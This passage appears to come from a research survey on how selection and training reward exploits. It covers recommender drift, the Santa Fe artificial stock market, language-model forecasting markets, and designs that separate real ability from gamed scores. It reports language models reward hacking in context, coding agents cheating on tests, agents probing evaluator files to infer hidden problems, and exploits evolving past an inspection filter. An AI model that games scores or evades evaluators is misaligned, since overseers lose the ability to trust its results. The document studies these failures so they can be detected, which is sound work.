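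Context swapping did not work here. All copies of the service started with the same readers, but the readerships diverged as the recommenders influenced them, so swapping made networks that had adapted to one readership serve another. This mainly hindered learning when there was no selection, and had no significant effect on how fast or how far the readers drifted when there was.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) repeated the simulation with 100 random seeds and found a more complicated effect. Swapping slowed learning at first, so interests drifted less, and a designer who stopped the experiment then would have thought the remedy worked. Later, swapping made the networks more accurate, apparently because training on varied readers kept them from fitting any one group too closely, and the drift became larger in the end.

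They point out two flaws in the method. Each learner returns to the same environment after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. The environments also become less alike over time, so comparing them no longer shows what would have happened to the same readers under a different recommender.

Farquhar and colleagues also provide better evidence that selection was rewarding drift. They changed the score used for selection so that it ignored any effect of the recommender on readers' interests. The networks still learned by gradient descent, but interests drifted less, with little loss of accuracy. Since only the selection score had changed, greater accuracy can't easily explain the difference in drift.

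Some drift remained, however. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed its readers' interests, because readers in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues call an environment like this unstable, meaning that behaviour can do harm in it even when it serves no incentive to change readers.

### From toy tests to larger systems

The two unit tests show that adding selection can change what a learner does without changing the loss or reward it is trained on. The environments are small enough to calculate what each behaviour earns, which leaves little room for another explanation. The tests are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice. A failure shows that a training procedure can reveal the incentive, but a pass is harder to interpret, because the same procedure may pass with ten learners and fail with a thousand.

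Engineers have usually applied population-based training under conditions that seem less likely to cause the problem. Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80. They applied selection every 2,000 training steps for translation networks, and after one to ten million steps of play for games. Gradient descent therefore had much longer to undo any behaviour that raised only the selection score. In the translation work there was no incentive to change the data, because a network's output does not affect the sentences in a fixed collection.

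Language models also learn at first from a fixed collection of text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that this training is less short-sighted than it looks. A model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, but it can reuse its calculations in later predictions, so training also shapes them to help with the rest of the text. This is a kind of planning ahead, but it isn't auto-induced shift because it doesn't change the text the model has to predict.

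The results of giving a finished language model the prisoner's dilemma test would be hard to interpret. The test was designed for learning algorithms, and a prompt that explains the rewards also reveals the benefit of cooperating. A model might cooperate only because it imitates people who would. Training it further in the test environment, with rewards only for the present step, would be closer to the original experiment.

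When a language model is in use, its outputs can affect its later input. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, study models that write to web pages, influence people and run commands on computers, then receive the results as input. They show that this loop can lead a model to optimize an objective, sometimes one that nobody stated, while causing harmful side effects. This happens through changes in the model's input during use and requires no selection among learners.

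## Simulated markets in which evolved forecasts move the price they forecast

In Krueger and colleagues' tests, each learner mainly influenced its own later data. In a market, traders all forecast the same price, and their trades together set it. A forecast may therefore come true if enough traders act on it, even if one trader could never make it come true alone.

The best-known simulated market in which evolved forecasts move the price they forecast is the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market, which researchers at the Santa Fe Institute began building in 1989. The economists Ramon Marimon and Thomas Sargent had predicted that evolving traders would quickly learn the prices given by standard economic theory. The economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist John Holland disagreed and built the market to test the prediction. LeBaron, in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market*,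 recalls that the team wanted to specify as little as possible in advance and let evolution determine most of the system's behavior.

### One period of trading

*Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) reports the main experiments. The market has 25 agents, 25 shares of one stock that pays a varying dividend, and a bond that pays fixed interest. Each agent holds 100 forecasting rules.

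A rule consists of a condition and a formula. The condition has 12 positions, one for each yes-or-no fact about the market, and each position requires a yes, requires a no, or is blank. Six of the facts compare the price with the dividend. Four concern trends, namely whether the price is above its average over the last 5, 10, 100 or 500 periods. The last two are dummies, one always yes and the other always no. The formula forecasts next period's price plus dividend by multiplying the current total by one number and adding another. For example, a rule might forecast that next period's total will be 96 percent of this period's if the price is above its 5-period average and not too high relative to the dividend.

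Each period has four steps:

1. The stock pays its dividend, and each agent finds which of its rules match the state of the market.
2. The agent makes a forecast from the most accurate of those rules.
3. The program sets the price at which the agents together want exactly 25 shares.
4. When the next price and dividend are known, the program updates a running average of each matching rule's squared error.

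In the third step, the number of shares an agent wants is

(forecast − (1 + r) × price) / (λ × V)

where r is the interest rate, λ measures how much the agent dislikes risk, and V is the variance it expects around its forecast.

A genetic algorithm periodically replaces each agent's worst rules with mutated copies or combinations of better ones, 20 at a time in the version that later researchers examined. The algorithm selects rules for accuracy rather than profit. Arthur and colleagues believed that selecting for profit would give similar results but had not proved it.

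### How a shared belief in a trend confirms itself

Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent, the dividend is always 10, and λ × V is 5. The price is then the average forecast minus 5, divided by 1.05. If every agent forecasts 110 (a price of 100 plus the dividend), the price is 100 and each agent wants one share. The forecast is correct, so 100 is a fixed point, which economists call the rational-expectations price.

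Now suppose chance pushes the price up to 102. Twenty agents follow a rule that if the price has just risen, the next price will be 5 above the last one. The other five still expect a price of 100. The trend followers forecast 117 including the dividend, which raises the average forecast to 115.6 and the price to 105.3. Each trend follower buys until it holds 1.28 shares, and each of the other five ends up owing 0.12 of a share.

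| Period | Price | Trend followers' forecast of next price | Others' forecast | Actual next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.3 | 107.0 | 100 | 107.9 |
| 2 | 107.9 | 110.3 | 100 | 109.8 |
| 3 | 109.8 | 112.9 | 100 | 111.3 |

The trend followers' forecasts are wrong by less than 2 in each period, while the other agents' forecasts are wrong by 8 to 11. A program that selects rules for accuracy will therefore favour the trend rule, even though nothing about the stock has changed. If only one agent had used that rule, the price would have fallen to 100.3 and then to 100, and that agent's forecast of 107 would have been the worst in the market.

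The rise slows as the price approaches 116, because the bond's interest becomes more attractive compared with the fixed dividend. The trend rule now forecasts too high a price, and a rule that expects no change becomes more accurate. If the 20 agents switch to that rule, the price falls back towards 100 and the bubble ends without any bad news.

*Complexity in Economic and Financial Markets* (Arthur, 1995) describes this mechanism and also gives an example of a belief that undermines itself. If the price rises and falls in a regular cycle, agents that notice this will buy at the bottom and sell at the top. Their trades flatten the cycle, which makes their belief in it false. Selection for accuracy should therefore keep self-reinforcing beliefs and remove self-defeating ones.

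### Slow and fast evolution

Arthur and colleagues ran a slow version of the market, in which the genetic algorithm changed each agent's rules every 1,000 periods on average, and a fast version, in which it changed them every 250 on average. They ran each version 25 times for 250,000 periods, starting with forecasts scattered around the rational-expectations values. Two other settings differed between the versions, but the researchers later found much the same results when they varied only how often the rules changed.

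In the slow market, prices quickly settled near the rational-expectations value, the agents' forecasts became similar, and few shares changed hands. The fast market had temporary bubbles and crashes, about three times as much trading, and turbulent periods that alternated with calm ones, as in real markets. The bubbles were modest, and the fast market's prices look much like the rational-expectations ones when plotted together. Arthur and colleagues doubled the difference in a separate chart to make it easier to see.

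To find out whether agents were following trends, Arthur and colleagues counted the trend positions in the rules that required a yes or a no. These filled positions became rare in the slow market. In the fast market they became more common, levelled off by about period 150,000, and were still there in informal runs of a million periods. Selection worked slightly against filled positions, so the researchers concluded that they survived because they helped agents forecast.

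They concluded that the fast market's behaviour was not an artefact of their design, because it had persisted when they varied the settings and the learning method.

### A bias in the mutation routine

Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, rewrote the program and traced the spread of trend positions largely to the routine that mutates conditions. This routine picks each position with 3 percent probability. A filled position becomes blank two times in three and otherwise switches between yes and no. A blank position becomes yes, becomes no or stays blank with equal probability.

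The designers thought this would keep the number of filled positions constant on average. But if a share P of the positions is filled and the routine picks all of them, the new share is

P/3 + 2(1 − P)/3 = (2 − P)/3

This equals P only when half the positions are filled. In practice, fewer than one in 20 were. Suppose 20 of 1,000 positions are filled. The routine picks about 30 positions, nearly all blank. It fills about 20 of these and erases, on average, less than one filled position. The number of filled positions in the new rules therefore almost doubles, whatever is happening in the market.

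Other parts of the program removed filled positions, so their number settled where additions and removals balanced. Ehrentreich argues that faster evolution raised this level because the mutation routine ran more often. If so, the fast market would have had more trend positions than the slow one even if those positions were useless.

*A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model* (Ehrentreich, 2004) gives further reasons to doubt that the filled positions were helping agents. A much higher penalty for filled positions hardly reduced their number. Positions about trends were no more common than those about dividends. Agents mostly used their more general rules, so many filled positions had little effect on what the agents did.

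Arthur and colleagues had included the two dummy positions as controls, which could have exposed the bias. They wrote that trend-following could be said to have emerged if trend positions were filled significantly more often than the dummies. But their evidence was a chart comparing trend positions in the slow and fast markets, and the mutation bias would also produce a difference there. Changing the settings could not rule out the bias either while the mutation routine stayed the same.

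### What survived the correction

Ehrentreich's corrected routine fills positions with a probability that depends on how many are already filled, so mutation leaves the number filled unchanged on average. Trend positions then disappeared from most agents' rules at every speed tested, and dividend positions disappeared too. The table compares price behaviour in the two versions. Excess kurtosis is higher when extreme price movements are more common, and the next column gives the share of runs in which a statistical test detected clustering of turbulent periods.

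| Periods between rule changes | Version | Excess kurtosis | Runs with clustered turbulence | Trading volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Original | 0.072 | 44% | 0.355 |
| 1,000 | Corrected | 0.004 | 20% | 0.244 |
| 250 | Original | 0.320 | 100% | 0.706 |
| 250 | Corrected | 0.001 | 40% | 0.271 |
| 20 | Corrected | 0.050 | 48% | 0.876 |
| 1 | Corrected | 9.046 | 100% | 1.359 |

Faster evolution still made the market more turbulent, but strong effects now required far more frequent rule changes. Agents abandoned trend positions at these speeds too, so self-confirming trend rules are unlikely to be the cause. The constant replacement of forecasting formulas seems a better explanation.

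Agents in the corrected market could still use these positions when there was a pattern to find. When Ehrentreich made the dividend alternate regularly between high and low, agents filled some of the positions and forecast more accurately than agents whose rules had no conditions.

The corrected routine was also flawed, because once all of an agent's trend positions were blank, mutation had zero probability of filling one. Ehrentreich had noticed this in 2002 and suggested setting a minimum probability, but did not use one in the experiments. Without the penalty for filled positions, some agents ended up with every position blank and others with every position filled, as one would expect if the number of filled positions were changing at random.

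In *Selection, Genetic Drift, and Technical Trading* (2008), a chapter of a later book, Ehrentreich attributes the disappearance of filled positions to genetic drift, meaning random changes in what a finite population inherits. The disappearance therefore does not show, as the earlier papers claimed it did, that the agents had learned that trends were useless. Earnings are better evidence. When agents with the original and corrected routines traded in the same market, the two groups became equally wealthy, even after most of the corrected agents had stopped using conditions.

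The bias also affects conclusions that others drew from the market. *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, by Joshi, Parker and Bedau, reported that each trader earned more by using trend rules, whatever the others did, but that all would have earned more if nobody had used them. In the corrected market, Ehrentreich found that access to trend rules gave traders only a slight advantage, which disappeared once prices had settled.

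### Markets with human forecasters

Laboratory experiments can test whether people's forecasts confirm themselves, without a mutation routine to bias the result. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, people earn money for predicting a price, and a computer calculates the price from their predictions. *Heterogeneity of beliefs and trade in experimental asset markets* traces the design to a 1993 study by Marimon and others, and notes that Cars Hommes and others applied it to asset prices in 2005.

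Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, describe a 2009 experiment by Peter Heemeijer, Hommes and others. Groups of six people predicted a price for 50 periods. They could see past prices and their own predictions but not one another's. In some groups, a higher average prediction A raised the price:

price = (20/21) × (A + 3) + noise

This resembles a stock market, where people buy what they expect to rise. In other groups, a higher average prediction lowered the price:

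price = (20/21) × (123 − A) + noise

This resembles a crop market, where farmers who expect a high price plant more, which lowers the price. The noise was small, with a standard deviation of half a unit. The rational-expectations price is 60 in both markets.

The first formula is almost the same as the one in the invented example of the trend followers, since dividing by 1.05 equals multiplying by 20/21. One difference is that people in the laboratory predicted the price their predictions were about to set, whereas the Santa Fe agents' forecasts are for the following period.

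A participant earned 1,300 points minus about 26.5 times the squared error of the prediction, and nothing if the error was 7 or more. Suppose all six people predict 70. If higher predictions raise the price, the price is about 69.5 and each person earns 1,294 points. If higher predictions lower the price, it is about 50.5 and they earn nothing. When higher predictions raise the price, a group's predictions can therefore be far from the rational-expectations price and still earn almost the maximum, as long as its members agree.

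Where predictions lowered the price, groups usually reached 60 within about ten periods, and their predictions did not generally follow trends. Where predictions raised it, prices swung widely around 60 and some groups never settled. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that people in these groups extrapolated with an average strength of 0.67, where 1 means expecting the latest price change to repeat in full and 0 means ignoring it.

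These results support Arthur's mechanism, in which following a trend succeeds when predictions push the price in the direction predicted. They do not show that selection for accuracy would produce trend followers, because the participants already had their own ideas about prices. The experimenters also chose how strongly predictions affected the price.

In most of these experiments, people only make forecasts and a computer does the trading. A 2017 study by Te Bao, Hommes and Tomasz Makarewicz had people do both. Those who expected higher returns tended to buy more, but fewer than a quarter of participants traded optimally given their own forecasts. The Santa Fe agents always did, so people's beliefs may affect prices less predictably than those of simulated agents.

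### Markets with language models

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the laboratory experiment with six copies of a language model in place of the people. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2024, with nearly the same instructions as the human participants received. The models always saw the full price history. The researchers varied how random the models' answers were and how many of its own previous answers, with the reasoning behind them, each model could see. The table shows typical results when each model could see three previous answers and randomness was at its highest setting.

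| Forecasters | Higher predictions raise the price | Higher predictions lower the price |
|---|---|---|
| People | Wide swings, only sometimes settling | Near 60 within about 10 periods |
| GPT-3.5 | Wide, slower swings without settling | Near 60 after about 25 periods |
| GPT-4 | Quickly steady, slightly above 60 | Near 60 after 10 to 15 periods |

Like people, both models followed trends when predictions raised the price and generally ignored them when predictions lowered it. The six copies resembled one another more than the human participants did. Memory made a large difference. When GPT-4 had access only to its latest answer, prices did not settle in either kind of market.

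The researchers examined one GPT-3.5 bubble closely. The price formula is linear, with no built-in turning point, and the models kept writing that they expected the price to keep rising. In period 39, one model predicted 2.5 units less than it had before, although its written reasoning still forecast a rise. The price stopped climbing, and the other models began to predict a fall over the next few periods. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the low prediction to the random setting. If they are right, noise ended the bubble, and the models' written explanations would not have revealed the cause.

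In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models made the trading decisions as well as the forecasts. They usually traded near the stock's fundamental value and seldom produced the booms and crashes common among human traders. Most of the models also forecast prices more accurately than people did. These results fit GPT-4's steady prices in the forecasting experiment better than GPT-3.5's long bubbles. The two studies used different markets and models, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the trading rules.

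## Measurement designs that separate real ability from an exploited score

A second population with the same mutation routine but random selection would probably have exposed the bias in the Santa Fe market much sooner, because trend positions would have spread in that population too.

### Would the trait have persisted without selection?

Researchers call a population of this kind a neutral shadow. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, built one for Echo, a simulated world in which agents fight, trade and mate. Whenever an agent is born in Echo, the program copies a random member of the shadow, with the same mutation rate. Whenever an agent dies, the program deletes a random member. Births and deaths therefore happen at the same times in both populations, but a genome's usefulness has no effect on whether it survives in the shadow.

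To compare the two, the researcher chooses a type of component, such as a gene or a whole genome, and gives each component a counter that rises by 1 for every time step in which it exists. Total activity is the sum of the counters of all components now present. New activity covers only components that have recently passed a threshold, which the researcher sets by using the shadow to find how long a component could easily last by chance.

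When Echo's agents seldom interacted and the tax on their resources was low, their genomes accumulated no more activity on average than those in the shadow. When the agents interacted often and the tax was higher, their genomes accumulated clearly more activity than the shadow's. Activity did not grow without limit in either case, whereas it seems to in the fossil record, where the number of families keeps rising.

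Raw activity figures can be misleading. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) ran 20 simulations, each two million steps long, of agents that eat one another and clone themselves. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs. After they subtracted the shadow's activity, it was bounded in all 20, and new activity was mostly zero. They judged the curves by eye. They also counted only genes, so an analysis of whole species might give different results.

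The best-known success is Geb, Alastair Channon's world of agents that reproduce with and kill one another under the control of evolving neural networks. In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon reported that Geb was the first self-contained artificial system with unbounded activity by these statistics. He also made two criticisms of the test. First, a shadow drifts away from the real population, so after millions of steps it no longer shows what random selection would do to the genes now present. Second, one gene that never disappears can make the mean activity rise forever. When Channon used the median instead, Geb's advantage over its shadow appeared bounded.

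Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* corrects both faults. Every 1,000 steps, the program resets the shadow to match the real population. A gene gains a point if it survives the next interval only in the real population, and loses one if it survives only in the shadow. Gains and losses balance on average for a gene that makes no difference to survival. If a useful gene lasts through 100 intervals and the shadow loses it in 40 of them, its score is 40, where the old method would have counted 100. Geb passed this stricter test too, including on the median. Five of the 20 runs failed. Three populations effectively died out, and two stagnated when their only species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small populations, which could not exceed 400 agents.

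In *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon describes how Adam Stout and Lee Spector tried to break the test. They built deliberately unlifelike systems, some with only random drift and some with simple fitness functions. None passed, which is reassuring about false positives. However, Channon also says that Geb's behaviour soon becomes hard to observe directly, and advises researchers to look at what has evolved as well as at the statistics. Geb was still the only artificial system to have passed, so the test's one positive result is hard to check by watching the agents.

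A more basic limitation is that the shadow can show that selection favoured a trait, but not whether the trait serves the designer's intended goal or is an exploit. The hiding forager would pass easily, since its genes spread much faster than they would under random selection. So would the stationary colonies in PolyWorld before Yaeger deducted the offspring's energy from their parents. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) makes the related criticism that activity statistics do not distinguish novelty that builds on earlier novelty from novelty that does not.

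Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, note that a gene can also accumulate activity when selection merely keeps it unchanged, and that shadows are hard to build for many systems. They replace the shadow with a persistence filter. The program marks every lineage, waits a set number of generations, and analyses only the original genomes that still have descendants. It then measures how much these genomes have changed, how many are new, how diverse they are, and how complex the most complex one is, based on the number of positions whose removal would lower fitness.

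The complexity measure gave sensible results in Avida. When organisms only had to copy themselves, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off as selection favoured shorter code. It kept rising when organisms were also rewarded for logic tasks. But lineages can pass the filter by luck, because some survive even when selection is random. In a simpler model, Dolson and colleagues found that a high mutation rate kept producing apparent novelty, since drift preserved new lineages long enough to pass. Channon regards persistence alone as an inadequate substitute for a shadow. Dolson and colleagues think drift can be worth measuring, and suggest that researchers might use both methods.

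### Does the ability hold outside the simulator?

Selection can also favour a controller because of something that exists only in the simulator, like the vanishing fireballs in *World Models*. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), Jakobi proposed a way to prevent this without making the simulator more accurate. The designer identifies and models the real-world features that the behaviour needs, such as how a distance sensor responds to a wall. Everything else in the simulation counts as an artefact. The program randomises the artefacts for each trial, widely enough that no controller can rely on them and still score well every time. It also varies the modelled features slightly, so that controllers tolerate errors in the model.

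Repeated trials are essential to this method. Suppose an exploit works perfectly when some artefact falls within a particular fifth of its range and fails otherwise. In a single trial, one exploiting controller in five gets a perfect score. If each controller has ten trials and the program counts only the worst score, the chance of a perfect score is about one in ten million. The temperature setting in *World Models* works on the same principle, but it randomises all of the network's predictions, including those the controller ought to use.

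Jakobi tested the method on the gantry robot at the University of Sussex. Its controller had to tell a triangle from a square by sight and steer towards the triangle. Controllers that succeeded reliably in simulation were also very robust on the real robot, even in extremely noisy conditions.

The method fails if the designer overlooks an artefact, as Ellefsen and his colleagues overlooked the alternation of food and poison. Noise in the wrong place can also remove behaviour the designer wants, as when Kaiser and Hamann's swarms stopped forming lines because their sensors had become unreliable.

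In *The Transferability Approach*, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) hypothesize that a controller's efficiency in simulation conflicts with its transfer to the real robot. The controllers that score highest in simulation often exploit physics the simulator gets wrong. During evolution, the researchers run a few controllers on the robot and measure how far each one's behaviour departs from its simulated behaviour. They then fit a model that predicts this disparity for all the other controllers from their behaviour in simulation.

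The algorithm selects for both a high simulated score and a low predicted disparity between simulation and robot. It keeps every controller that no other controller beats on both. Suppose one controller walks 1.2 metres in simulation but only 0.3 on the robot, a second walks 0.9 and 0.8, and a third stands still in both. Selecting only for simulated distance would choose the first, while selecting only for transfer would choose the third, whose simulated and real distances are both zero. The second is kept only when the algorithm uses both objectives.

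In a 2010 experiment, Koos and colleagues used the approach to evolve walking for a real four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. They needed only a few trials on the robot to find efficient controllers that transferred well, whereas evolving directly on the hardware can require thousands.

However, the predicted disparity is also a proxy. Evolution can find controllers for which the prediction is wrong, just as it found states in which the learned game was wrong, and only more trials on the robot will reveal these errors. Good transfer also doesn't show that the robot is doing the intended task, since a real robot arm would flip the Lego block as readily as a simulated one.

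### Was the prediction right without its own influence?

A real-world test is no safeguard if the agent's predictions change the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring a prediction only when nobody has seen it. They were thinking of an Oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, which might choose answers that manipulate its readers. In their design, a random event occasionally hides the answer. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. If people do see the answer, the Oracle gets a reward of zero. For a score S,

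reward = S if the answer is hidden, and 0 otherwise

A hidden answer cannot affect the outcome, so a proper scoring rule again rewards honesty. In the earlier example, stating p gave an event the probability 0.1 + 0.8p, and extreme forecasts had an advantage. If the probability is 0.3 when nobody sees a forecast, a hidden forecast of 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.3 for a forecast of 0 and 0.7 for a forecast of 1.

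The forecast estimates what would happen if nobody saw it, so it can be wrong once people do. When people see the forecast of 0.3, the probability becomes 0.34. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured a similar gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. The companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25 when the predictions were hidden. When a prediction was public, the company's profit was 70 percent of what it would have been with the prediction hidden, plus 60 percent of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. For example, it would correctly predict a hidden profit of 6, but publishing that prediction would raise the profit to 7.8. The only accurate public prediction for that company is 10.5.

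*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram of two worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second world, so the system isn't rewarded for the answer's effect on people who read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides answers only inside the model the system uses for planning. People can still read the real answers, but the forecasts then depend on how well that model represents a world without those answers.

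Scoring only the predictions whose answers are hidden leaves less data. If a designer hides the answers to 5 percent of 10,000 predictions, only 500 produce a score. Suppose the true hidden probability is 0.3, one agent always states 0.3, and another always states 0.4. The first agent's expected squared error is lower by 0.01. If both predict the same events, each needs 336 scored predictions for this difference to reach twice its standard error, which means making 6,720 predictions in total. If each agent lives in its own world, each needs 1,680 scored predictions, so 500 are too few. An agent that makes only 20 predictions in its life has a 36 percent chance of never receiving a score.

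With several agents, the designer would have to hide all their forecasts in the same period. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a hidden question to a second Oracle, because the first would then have to predict a world that reacts to the second. Similarly, if only one forecast is hidden in a simulated market with 25 traders, the other 24 could still move the price.

The proposal also assumes that each answer is a separate episode. In an evolutionary simulation, the world usually persists, and an agent's fitness depends on its whole life. Suppose an event starts with a probability of 0.5, and each visible prediction permanently moves that probability 1 percent of the way towards the stated value. An honest agent states 0.5, which changes nothing, and has an expected squared error of 0.25 on its hidden predictions. Another agent always states 1, so its visible predictions gradually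 move the probability towards 1.

| Visible predictions so far | Probability after always stating 1 | Expected error of next hidden prediction | Honest agent's expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 69 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.25 |

Over 10,000 predictions, the second agent's average error on the 500 hidden ones is about 0.005. Selection would strongly favour this agent, although none of its scored predictions influenced the outcome it predicted. Counterfactual scoring therefore stops working once earlier visible predictions have changed a world that persists from one prediction to the next.

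In a simulation, unlike in a real bank or market, the designer can run a second copy of the world in which none of the agent's predictions has ever been visible, and score the agent only there. The probability stays at 0.5 in that copy, so the honest agent's error is 0.25 and the other agent's is 0.5. This should remove the incentive more completely than context swapping, where learners eventually return to environments they have influenced. However, the designer must run every world twice, and agents that can tell the test copy from the main world may behave differently in each, as Ofria's organisms did in Avida.

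### Does an independent measure agree?

The simplest check is often to measure the ability in a way that selection never used. In *Janus* (2026), a model trained on variants of a fluorescent protein guided a search for brighter ones. As the search moved away from the proteins the model had learned from, its predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. A researcher who looked only at the predicted scores would have thought the search was going well.

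In evolutionary search with language models, the independent measure is usually a set of held-out problems. *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that evolves ways to label documents for a search engine. The researchers keep the test data out of the search entirely. They give the candidate programs two thirds of the training data and use the remaining third for feedback during the search. That third is new to each program, but the search selects programs that do well on it, so only the test data can show whether the improvement is general.

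Held-out problems are more informative when they differ in kind from the ones used in the search. Pinville, Koos and colleagues note in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that controllers tested in one or a few environments are not guaranteed to work in new ones. *AdaEva* (2026) rescored evolved algorithms on problems from a different distribution, for 14 combinations of search method, task and language model. Its method adapts how much testing each candidate receives, and it ranked best or nearly best in every combination. No fixed amount of testing did well in all of them.

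Luck affects held-out scores as well. If 20 evolved programs are equally good and each held-out score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will overstate its program's ability by nearly two points on average. The winner therefore needs a fresh test. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) criticises the common practice of ranking search methods using only one to three runs and a single fixed budget, which makes such luck hard to detect.

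Held-out data must also stay secret from programs that can read error messages and files. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports an audit of 90 runs in which language model agents designed algorithms and the evaluator scored them on hidden problems. Of 131 failed evaluations, 120 revealed the location of the evaluator's files, but no program used this information. In three analyses, agents tried to work out the hidden problems from their scores. An agent in one run claimed to have succeeded, but only 1.1 percent of its values matched, about what chance would produce. The hidden problems stayed secret in these runs, but the attempts suggest that it would be unwise to rely on agents not looking for them.

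Even a secret test can share a flaw with the original score. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a search for programs that balance the workload across a model's many specialised parts, called experts. One program achieved an excellent balance by giving 97 percent of the experts zero weight. New workloads would not have exposed this if the test still measured only balance. Similarly, a new grid would not expose the hiding forager if it also had a safe corner.

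*EvilGenie* (2025) tested how well held-out tests detect cheating by programming agents. On problems with clear instructions, no program that cheated outright passed all the held-out tests, although some that relied on rules of thumb did. But a failed test did not always mean cheating, and some agents cheated and still failed the visible tests. Held-out tests were a useful first filter before a slower inspection of the code.

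### When a check becomes part of selection

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system that automatically filters out exploits. After a program passes its evaluation, a separate agent reads the code to check whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper bars suspicious programs from becoming parents, so a single exploit cannot take over the population. This is sensible, but it also makes the agent's verdict part of what the search selects for.

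Suppose a population of 10,000 programs contains 100 exploits, and the inspector recognises 95 of them. If the designer removes those 95, and each of the five it cannot recognise leaves twice as many copies as a legitimate program, their descendants outnumber the legitimate programs after 11 generations. The inspector then detects no exploits, although they make up most of the population. If the designer had used the inspector only for a final report, it would have recognised about 95 percent of the exploits, but they would have spread sooner.

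In Avida, Ofria's first filter produced much the same result. Comparing each organism with its ancestors in the main population worked because it measured the unwanted trait directly. Dharna and colleagues describe a more recent case in which researchers evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored the answers, and the search found prompts that made this second model label safe answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced the scores with direct comparisons between answers, which were harder to exploit.

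People can let a held-out test influence selection without noticing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a typical workflow with AlphaEvolve: run a small search, find out why the held-out results lag behind the optimised ones, correct the set-up and run a larger search. These corrections are good engineering, but each one uses information from the held-out data. After several rounds, those data are a less independent test, even though the search itself never used them.

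Some researchers update the evaluator along with the population. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), evaluators evolve alongside the agents they judge, and a new evaluator replaces an old one only if it does well against a ground truth that no evaluator controls. Without this safeguard, agents and evaluators could converge on something useless. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the two can settle into a new form of exploitation that is harder to detect.

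Direct observation can reveal exploits that nobody thought to measure. Krcah saw at once that the record-breaking jumpers were falling over. Observation is less reliable when behaviour is hard to interpret, as in Geb, or when a correct solution looks wrong, as Hodjat's rules did. Observers also can't watch every agent, so they should watch a random sample as well as the top scorers, which may not be typical.

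| Design | Failure it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral shadow | Traits that persist through luck or biased mutation | Exploits that selection favours |
| Persistence filter | Mutants that soon die out | Lineages that last through luck |
| Noise on artefacts | Reliance on artefacts the designer has listed | Artefacts the designer has overlooked |
| Transferability | Behaviour that works only in the simulator | Errors in the predicted disparity, and exploits that also work on the robot |
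| Counterfactual scoring | Gains from a prediction's effect on its own outcome | Gains from earlier visible predictions or other agents' forecasts |
| Second world with all predictions hidden | Gains from any of the agent's own predictions | Agents that recognise the test environment |
| Held-out environments | Skill limited to the cases used in selection | Flaws that both sets of cases share |
| Inspection of code or behaviour | Exploits that an observer can recognise | Subtle exploits, especially after selection for passing inspection |
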